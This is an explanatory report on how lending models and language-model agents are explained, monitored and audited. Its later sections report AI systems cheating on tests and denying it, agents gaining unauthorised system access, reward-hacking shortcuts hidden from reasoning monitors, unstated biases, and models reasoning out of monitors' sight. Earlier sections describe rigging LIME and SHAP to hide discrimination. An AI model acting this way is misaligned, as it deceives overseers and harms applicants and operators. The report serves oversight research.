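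Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Once the top layers were random, its positive and negative scores had almost no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the shape of the picture remains visible. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

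Later researchers found limits to the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on some specially designed tasks. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that randomising part of a network may not change how it works very much, so an unchanged explanation could be correct. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image classifier and reports that the maps changed a great deal, as they should.

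The check is better at ruling methods out than at approving them, because passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some of the methods that failed the check had done well on other measures. A bank could run a version of it in an afternoon by swapping its scoring model for a random one and explaining the same refusals. If the applicants get much the same reasons as before, those reasons come from their forms rather than from the model.

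### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of models, an attribution showing that income counted against an applicant doesn't imply that a higher income would help. Applicants tend to read attributions as advice, so they may wrongly assume that it does.

For example, suppose two models use income as their only input, and the stand-in values come from two past applicants who earn $20,000 and $60,000. The new applicant earns $40,000.

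| Income | Chance of approval, model A | Chance of approval, model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| $40,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $60,000 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Both models give her a chance of 0.50, and past applicants average 0.60 under both. The attributions have to add up to the difference, and income is the only input, so it gets −0.10 under both models, even though a raise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B.

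The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for the stand-in cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

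Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the stand-in values must lie outside that neighbourhood. The range of possible models must also be rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near her and bend as needed further off, which is true of ordinary neural networks. Under these assumptions, they show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution you care to name, some model has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell a model in which a raise helps from one in which it hurts. Any rule for guessing is bound by

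specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of spotting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it isn't. A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and no rule that relies on the attribution alone can guarantee a better combination.

This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't prove that attributions usually mislead. For a model that is a weighted sum, like the scorecard, they correctly show which way each input moves the output. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, with ten neural networks for each. They tested how well attributions could show whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients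 and LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, but not reliably, and on images no method clearly beat guessing.

Their alternative is to run the model more often. Suppose the bank wants to know whether small changes in one input, up to 0.05, ever move the output by 0.01 or more. If the output can't change faster than the input, each randomly chosen trial has at least a 40% chance of detecting such a movement, so five trials will detect it about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). The number of runs needed rises steeply when many inputs vary together, to roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. But the applicant's question is much narrower. To find out whether earning $45,000 would have got her the loan, the bank can enter that income and run the model once.

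### When explanations disagree

Two methods can both be faithful and still give different reasons, because they measure different things. One simple method removes one input at a time from the applicant's full set. Without income, her chance of approval would be 0.30 instead of 0.20, so income gets −0.10. Debt also gets −0.10, and late payments get −0.20. The Shapley values for the same case were −0.092 for income and −0.117 for debt, because they also count debt's effect when other inputs are missing. If the bank had to name two reasons, it would choose debt over income using the Shapley values, but would have no basis for choosing between them using the simpler method.

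Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about disagreements between explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan for which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The interviewees minded when the top factors, their order or their direction didn't match, but few minded the numbers being different, since the methods use different scales.

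The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had twenty inputs, than on the COMPAS data, which had seven. They disagreed severely about a network that sorted news stories by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, score individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

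In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition seems particularly risky because, if a model has learned a strange rule, the faithful explanation will look wrong.

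In the study's best-known finding, 12 of 14 practitioners (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to settle a disagreement. A sample that small can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy. This could spare a bank some choices between conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't make an explanation faithful to the model, because two methods that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer.

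Explanations can also change when a bank retrains its model. Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can match the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so one model may rely more on income and another on the ratio, with equal accuracy. A ranking that stays the same for both models must then be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

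They also calculated that, in an idealised version of boosted trees, the attributions of two equally useful inputs with correlation ρ differ by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.8 this is about 2.8, so whichever input the first tree used will look almost three times as important as the other. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions and reporting ties where the models rank factors differently. This suits an engineer who wants to know which factors matter in general, which is what their rankings measure. It is less suitable for a refusal letter, because only one of the 25 models refused the applicant. If the other 24 relied on income, income might rank high in the average even though the model that refused her barely used it. She is owed the reasons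 for the score she received, even if another training run would have produced different reasons.

### Explanations that hide a bias

All this assumes that the bank is trying to get the explanation right. If it isn't, a model can discriminate by race while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to something harmless, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed.

These methods test a model by feeding it altered cases, many of which look nothing like real people. A dishonest developer can exploit this weakness by building a model that distinguishes real cases from artificial ones. The model uses race to decide cases that look real, and some innocuous input to decide cases that look artificial. The explanation is then based mostly on the innocuous behaviour, so it describes the artificial cases fairly well but not the model's decisions about real loan applicants.

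*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. Drawing the altered cases from people who resemble the applicant should also make the attack harder, because the model would have less to detect. But neither defence rules out other attacks, and an auditor who sees only the explanation method's output can't be sure that none is being used.

A lender might not even need to rig the model. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) imagined a decision-maker who picks whatever true statement best defends each decision. They used records of 6,172 people from Broward County, where courts used COMPAS. Each justification could mention at most two or three facts about the person, had to leave out race, sex and age, and had to describe a group whose reoffending rate differed significantly from the average. For example, the decision-maker could say that people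 who face a felony charge and have two earlier juvenile felonies are less likely to reoffend, which anyone could check against public records.

The researchers held back 1,235 cases and tried to justify the decisions of four systems. Citing at most two facts, they could defend 91% of the original COMPAS classifications, 88% of those from a system that ranked people by race, and 83% of those from a system that decided at random. For 68% of the people, they could find one acceptable justification for "low risk" and another for "high risk".

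This is an old trick in statistics. If you try enough combinations of facts, some will look significant by chance. The person who gets the letter sees only the combination that worked, and she can't tell that the stated reason had nothing to do with how the model reached its decision.

Zhou and Joachims examined whether an auditor who saw every case and every justification could catch this. For each justification, they measured what share of the people it fitted had received the same decision as the person who was given it. The average was 67% for COMPAS and 62% for the racist system, and they saw no obvious threshold for separating an honest simplification from a cover-up. The two systems were much easier to tell apart when they wrote their own justifications and allowed race as a factor. The figure for the racist system then rose to 92%, while the one for COMPAS rose only to 69%.

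An auditor with a record of the cases and decisions can make that comparison without any explanation from the decision-maker. Zhou and Joachims conclude that auditors should judge a system's fairness mainly by its outcomes. Their justifications were much cruder than LIME or SHAP, and a lender that used them would break the American rule that the reasons it gives must be the ones its system actually scored. But a refused applicant can't enforce that rule from her letter, so someone else has to.

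### Whether explanations help the people who read them

Even a faithful explanation has limited use if people don't act on it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that tested this. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states read descriptions of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged the likely cause. Some cases came with predictions from a normal AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

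The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The difference of about two points between the biased model's results with and without explanations could easily be due to chance, though the trial's results don't rule out a benefit of up to seven points.

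The heat maps did show that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this, but the models still misled most of them.

Results from other medical studies are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. They always saw the heat map last, so even that small gain might have come from looking at the scan again. In another, 118 people who weren't medical experts compared three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and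 satisfaction, though more trust is only a good thing if the model is reliable.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will appear helpful in such a test. The Michigan trial is more informative because it also included bad advice, which does harm when an explanation persuades someone to accept it.

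The strongest evidence for explanations comes from debugging, where LIME showed that the classifier relied on message headers, and integrated gradients showed that the network relied on the name "charles". These are individual successes rather than controlled trials, so they don't show how often engineers look at an explanation and miss the problem, or try to fix one that doesn't exist.

Still, engineers are likely to do better than clinicians because they are looking for faults, can compare hundreds of cases, and can test a suspicion by deleting the header and running the model again. A clinician has one patient, limited time and a prediction that is usually right. A loan officer reviewing refusals is probably closer to the clinician. This evidence suggests that giving the officer an explanation is not enough to ensure human oversight.

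### Monitoring explanations in use

Most of these tests happen once, before a model goes into use. But applicants change over time, so an explanation method that worked well on last year's applicants may do worse on this year's. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes a framework for tracking explanation quality every week, much as companies already track accuracy.

Its central measure is an "explainability debt score": the share of sampled decisions for which no available explanation is good enough. Each explanation gets a mark made up of three parts:

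quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is how much of the prediction the top eight inputs account for. Agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, and stability is how little the explanations for similar decisions change from week to week. In the case study, a decision counted as unexplained if its explanation's quality was below 0.75. Other parts of the framework extrapolate the trend, check high-stakes decisions daily and send cases to human reviewers.

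None of the three parts measures faithfulness. A method that gave the same few reasons whatever the model did could score well on coverage and stability. With perfect scores on both, it would need an agreement score of only 0.17 to pass. At that level, SHAP and LIME put about 58% of pairs of inputs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. A rigged model of the kind Slack and colleagues built might also pass, and Pathak acknowledges that companies could learn to improve the score without improving anything else.

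Pathak has tested TRACE on one system, a fraud detector that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Over a year, its accuracy held steady while the share of unexplained decisions rose from 11% to 23%, so steady accuracy doesn't guarantee steady explanation quality, at least as TRACE measures it. Pathak also claims that TRACE predicted six months ahead when the system would cross its limit of 25%, but the published figures don't support this. They show a rise of about 0.24 percentage points a week, not the 0.8 that Pathak reports, and 23% is still under the limit. From the 17% recorded in week 26, the share would reach 25% in about week 60 at the slower rate and week 36 at the faster one, while Pathak forecast week 50.

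Pathak also found that 78% of the unexplained decisions involved transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume. But 40% of each weekly sample came from that group by design, so the concentration is less surprising than it sounds. Nobody else appears to have tried the framework yet.

Checking groups separately is still a good idea. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* did this for a system that rates surgeons' skill from video and highlights the moments behind its rating. The researchers compared these highlights with ones chosen by human experts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At one hospital, the highlights were more reliable for one group of surgeons than for another (0.54 against 0.47). At a second there was no difference, and at a third they were less reliable for the first group (0.58 against 0.63). A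 single average or a test at only one hospital would have hidden this variation.

A bank doesn't have expert answers to compare its explanations with, but it can test them on the model. Each week it could take a sample of refusals, replace the factor named in each letter with a typical applicant's value, and run the model again. If a letter gives late payments as the reason and the score hardly moves after that change, an engineer should find out why before the bank sends more letters like it.

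## Explanations of language models and agents

The bank's scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs and outputs a single number, so the bank can check a refusal letter by changing one factor and rerunning the model. A language model has neither fixed inputs nor a single number as its output. Suppose the bank replaces the scoring model with a language model that reads the application, a letter from the employer and a credit report, then writes a one-page memo recommending whether to lend. The applicant's question is the same, but most of the methods described so far are poorly suited to a language model.

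### Why attribution is harder for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the applicant's file has 3,000 tokens, a program could treat each one as an input and score its effect on the model's output. But a word often means little without its neighbours. Deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment" reverses the meaning, so "not" might get a large score in her favour, but she would learn almost nothing from that score.

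Documents can also contain the same information. Suppose an applicant's form and credit report both mention her late payments, and her chance of approval is 0.60 with neither mention and 0.40 with one or both. Removing one mention changes nothing because the model can still read the other. A method that removes one input at a time therefore gives both mentions zero, and the explanation leaves out the late payments. Shapley values give each mention −0.10, which adds up to the correct total of −0.20, but someone still has to notice that both mentions are about the same late payments.

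The output is harder to explain than the input because the model writes its memo one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier sentences. A program can attribute the probability of the word "refuse" to the text before it. But if the previous sentence of the memo says that her debts are too high, much of the weight may fall on that sentence instead of on anything in her file. Someone would then have to explain that sentence too.

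Engineers can avoid some of this by scoring whole paragraphs or documents and by asking the model for a one-word answer. This is reasonable for a narrow question but doesn't help much with an agent, whose actions change what it reads next. An agent might look up the applicant's credit report by name and open the report of someone else with the same name. Even if every later step were sensible, an attribution for the refusal would faithfully point to the late payments in that report without showing that the report belonged to the wrong person.

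Real incidents can last for days, with no single output to explain. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Companies and researchers now use other kinds of evidence: the model's explanation of its answer, the reasoning it writes before answering, citations to documents, and analysis of its internal computation.

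### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model why it recommended refusal. It will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer is new text generated after the memo and isn't guaranteed to match the computation that produced the memo.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported on tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and looked for cheating. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, so an investigator who relied on interviewing the model would usually have got the wrong answer.

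*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that language models' explanations of what would have changed their own decisions, called counterfactual explanations, are also unreliable. The bank can at least check these. If the model's output says it would have approved the applicant with an income of $48,000, the bank can change the income in the file to $48,000 and run it again, preferably several times, since a language model may not give the same answer twice.

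*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that training on counterfactual cases makes models better at reporting which information they used. A bank would still want to rerun important cases to check those reports.

### Testing written reasoning

Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an account written afterwards, because it exists before the answer and can affect it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by planting sentences in models' reasoning, such as one about avoiding any mention of Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The planted sentences influenced what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this.

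Researchers usually measure how faithful a model's written reasoning is by planting a cue in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first with no cue and then with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believed the answer was D. If the model switched to the option the cue pointed to, Young counted it as influenced by the cue. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue. A model that switched to D and gave only a chemistry argument for it would be judged not to have acknowledged the cue.

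The faithfulness rate is

cases where the cue changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledged it ÷ all cases where the cue changed the answer

Across 10,276 influenced cases the rate was 69.7%. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, acknowledged the cue 89.9% of the time and the worst, Seed-1.6-Flash, 39.7%. Bigger models were not reliably more faithful. The kind of cue mattered a great deal:

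| What the cue said about the wrong answer | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data tags on the question list it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models more often acknowledged cues that suggested rule-breaking than cues that applied social pressure. This is a problem for the bank because a note in the file that a senior loan officer would refuse this applicant is much more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, so its influence might be among the easier ones to miss.

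These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. Young also tried a looser method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. With this method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor cue was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model's reasoning can mention the professor without acknowledging that the cue determined the answer. Earlier, Yanda Chen and colleagues had found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8% for a model of the same name. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer to rely on than any single rate.

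Some "influenced" answers may also be coincidental, since a model that changes its answer on a four-option question will sometimes pick the planted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, so the score covers only switches from a correct answer to the planted wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) adds that the result depends on where and how the cue is presented, so a model that passes with a cue in the question might fail with the same cue in a retrieved document.

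Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that when a cue influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned it in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. If the bank stored only the memos, it would lose most of these acknowledgements.

Closed commercial models have done no better on medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with misleading hints, which the models followed in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

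### A loan decision with an unstated reason

Planted cues such as "the answer is D" are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that might occur in ordinary use. Their program uses a language model to suggest attributes that could affect a decision, writes two versions of each case that differ in one attribute, and runs the model under test on both. It flags an attribute if the decisions shift in one direction more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

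One test used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, as the loan officer for 2,500 synthetic applications. Adding one sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, or roughly 90 more approvals. Among the pairs of applications, with and without that sentence, where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4%. In one such pair, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and wrote in the other that good credit outweighed it.

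An auditor who read only one of the explanations would probably have accepted it, because each cited a real figure from the file and its conclusion was defensible. To see the bias, the auditor would have had to compare the two.

Across the three tasks that Arcuschin and colleagues studied (loans, hiring and university admissions), the model openly cited the attribute in most of the combinations of model and attribute that they did not flag. The result therefore doesn't mean that reasoning usually hides such things. The bank could catch the openly cited cases by reading the reasoning. For the rest, it needs paired applications, which it can run without access to the inside of the model.

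### Citations to documents

A language model can also support its answer by citing documents. Often, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model marks which passage supports each claim. The bank's memo might say that the applicant has been in her job for 4 months and cite a line of the application.

This lets her or a loan officer open the application, see "14", and know that something went wrong between the form and the memo, without having to understand the model. A citation to the typed record would be much less useful, because the record also shows 4.

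But a cited passage may not support the claim, and a reader won't notice without opening the source. When Nelson Liu and colleagues checked four AI search engines in 2023, about a quarter of citations did not support the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Current systems may well do better.

Even an accurate citation shows only that the document supports the claim. The model may have learned the fact in training and found a passage to match it, or it may have relied on another document that it didn't cite. To test whether the cited passage mattered, the bank can remove it or change its figure, then run the model again. If the bank changes the cited figure to 14 months and the memo still gives 4, the figure came from somewhere else.

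Citations are also better at supporting facts than decisions. They can show where "4 months" and "two late payments" came from, but not why the model treated those facts as grounds for a refusal.

### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

Companies that rely on reading a model's reasoning depend on habits that training can change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

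Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the share of shortcuts a model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who monitored the run by counting those words would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

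The run was small and did not feed into any released model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty fairly clearly caused them to disappear. Google gives this as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has disclosed that it also accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

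AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is a less demanding standard for written reasoning than faithfulness, since reasoning can leave out a lot and still reveal a problem.

AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

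One of these properties is the model's need to write out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best of the models tested earlier had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. A loan decision probably takes less thought than a 40-minute competition problem. If so, a model like this could make the decision without writing down anything that mattered to the outcome.

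The institute's researchers also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this poor control as reassuring. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had very strong control, but nobody knew because the test for it did not exist when the model came out. Part of the apparent change in control may therefore come from better measurement.

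OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after their initial training also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, or on text produced by other models, can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more capable. If so, a check that works on the bank's current model may not work on its replacement.

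### Looking inside the model

The text a model writes can mislead, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the model's computation instead. Like TCAV, their work starts from activations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so researchers can't interpret the numbers one by one.

A feature dictionary breaks an activation into parts that people may be able to name. Engineers record a model's activations on a large amount of text, then train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation x from a few entries in the dictionary:

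x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction representing one entry, each f is how strongly that entry is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many entries at once, so nearly all of the f values are zero for any given text. Researchers then try to name each entry by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Unlike TCAV, a dictionary can reveal concepts that researchers didn't specify in advance.

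In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge, which is good evidence that the pattern influenced the answers and wasn't merely correlated with the topic.

An attribution graph traces a single answer by showing which of these entries activated which others, and how strongly each pushed the model towards its output. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph ran through entries for Texas before reaching "Austin". When they replaced the Texas entries with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

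The same research found that a model's explanation of its arithmetic did not match how it had computed the answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard schoolbook method of carrying the one.

These methods account for only part of what a model does. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary in 2024, its performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth as much computing power. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The methods have probably improved since then, but a lender has to be able to explain every refusal.

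No widely used product appears to rely on feature dictionaries or attribution graphs to explain its individual decisions. Developers use internal analysis mainly for research and for testing models before release. Some also run simple classifiers on a model's activations to flag dangerous requests. These classifiers can be useful, but they don't explain anything to the person affected. A bank that rents a model over the internet normally can't see the model's activations, so it would need the provider to analyze them.

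### What stored reasoning can prove

For now, written reasoning is usually the richest evidence a company can keep about why a language model acted as it did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors given only actions and final outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several organisations, recommends monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

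The bank's stored record, though, is text that the model produced, and some providers pass on only a summary of the reasoning. Either can give an investigator a good lead. If the reasoning includes "only 4 months in her current job", the investigator knows which figure to check against the form. If an agent's reasoning refers to a credit report for someone born in 1961 and the applicant was born in 1994, the investigator has probably found the error.

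The same text can't establish that the short time in the job caused the refusal. To test that, the bank has to change 4 to 14 and rerun the model enough times to separate the effect from the model's ordinary variation. If the bank copies the stated reason into a refusal letter without this test, it is telling the applicant something it hasn't checked.

A model's failure to mention a factor is even weaker evidence that the factor played no part in its decision. If a regulator suspects that the model treats applicants differently by religion, the bank could produce 10,000 memos that never mention religion, along with all the reasoning behind them, without disproving the suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only about one in eight of the pairs where changing the applicant's religion flipped its decision, so the regulator would do better to ask for the paired test.

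## What an audit trail records and how it is protected

Written reasoning, where a model produces any, is only a small part of a useful audit trail. For one decision by the scoring model, the bank would want to keep at least these items:

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:14:07 |
| Input | The forty values that reached the model, including 4 months in the job, and a reference to the scanned form |
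| Model and data versions | Scoring model 3.2, its training data, and the credit report of 2 March |
| Settings | Refuse above a 20% risk; the name of the manager who approved that limit |
| Output | 23% |
| Explanation | Short time in the job, with the explanation method, stand-in values and seed |
| Human review | None |
| Final action | Refusal letter, 4 March |

A reference to the scanned form takes less space than a copy, but it is useful only while the scan exists, so the bank has to keep the scan and the reference for as long as someone might dispute the decision.

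The output and the final action need separate entries because a loan officer can overrule the model. If the bank recorded only the refusal, nobody could tell whether an officer had agreed with a score of 23% or ignored a score of 12%. Writing "none" under human review is also useful, because a blank could mean that nobody reviewed the case or that nobody filled in the field.

If a language model wrote the recommendation, the settings would include the standing instructions that the bank sends with every application. Staff may change those instructions without changing the model, so Tuesday's memos could differ from Monday's even though the model's version number is the same.

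### What an agent adds

When an agent handles the application, one decision can involve dozens of steps. The agent might request a credit report, get no reply and ask again. It might then try to email the applicant's employer, but one of the bank's rules blocks the message. The agent rewrites the email, a loan officer approves the new version, and the agent sends it. A log of completed actions would show only one credit check and one approved email, so an auditor would not know that the agent had first tried to send something the bank forbids.

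The audit trail therefore has to record every call to a software tool, with its arguments (the details the agent supplied, such as the recipient) and its result. It must also record retries, blocked attempts and the rules that blocked them, approvals, and any task one agent handed to another.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each event: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent drew on, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The paper leaves out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. These are fair concerns, but the reasoning can give an investigator useful leads, so the bank should probably keep it in a separate store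 where the provider's contract allows.

Named fields also make a long log easier to search. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, 78 of them irrelevant, while a search by field returned only the right one. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

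*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that even a full list of tool calls can miss the cause of a failure. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that carries text between the model, its tools and its memory. When a long job no longer fits in the model's input, the harness may replace the earlier text with a summary. In one set of tests the paper cites, such summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. For example, a loan officer could tell the agent in the morning not to contact an applicant's employer, and by noon that instruction might be missing from the summary. If the agent then emailed the employer, the log would show the email but not what had happened to the instruction.

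Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to record each time it moves or rewrites text like this, and to count how often the agent has used each approval. The count would expose an agent that sent two emails on one approval. Current logs record much less. In an earlier study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, researchers replayed existing agent logs and found that few included approvals and none included timestamps.

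### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs in order to reach a verdict on something an agent did. They call the conditions dimensions, and each goes with a question:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a database query without its arguments or result |
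| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits the blocked email that came before the approved one |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the agent that sent the email but not the one that assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

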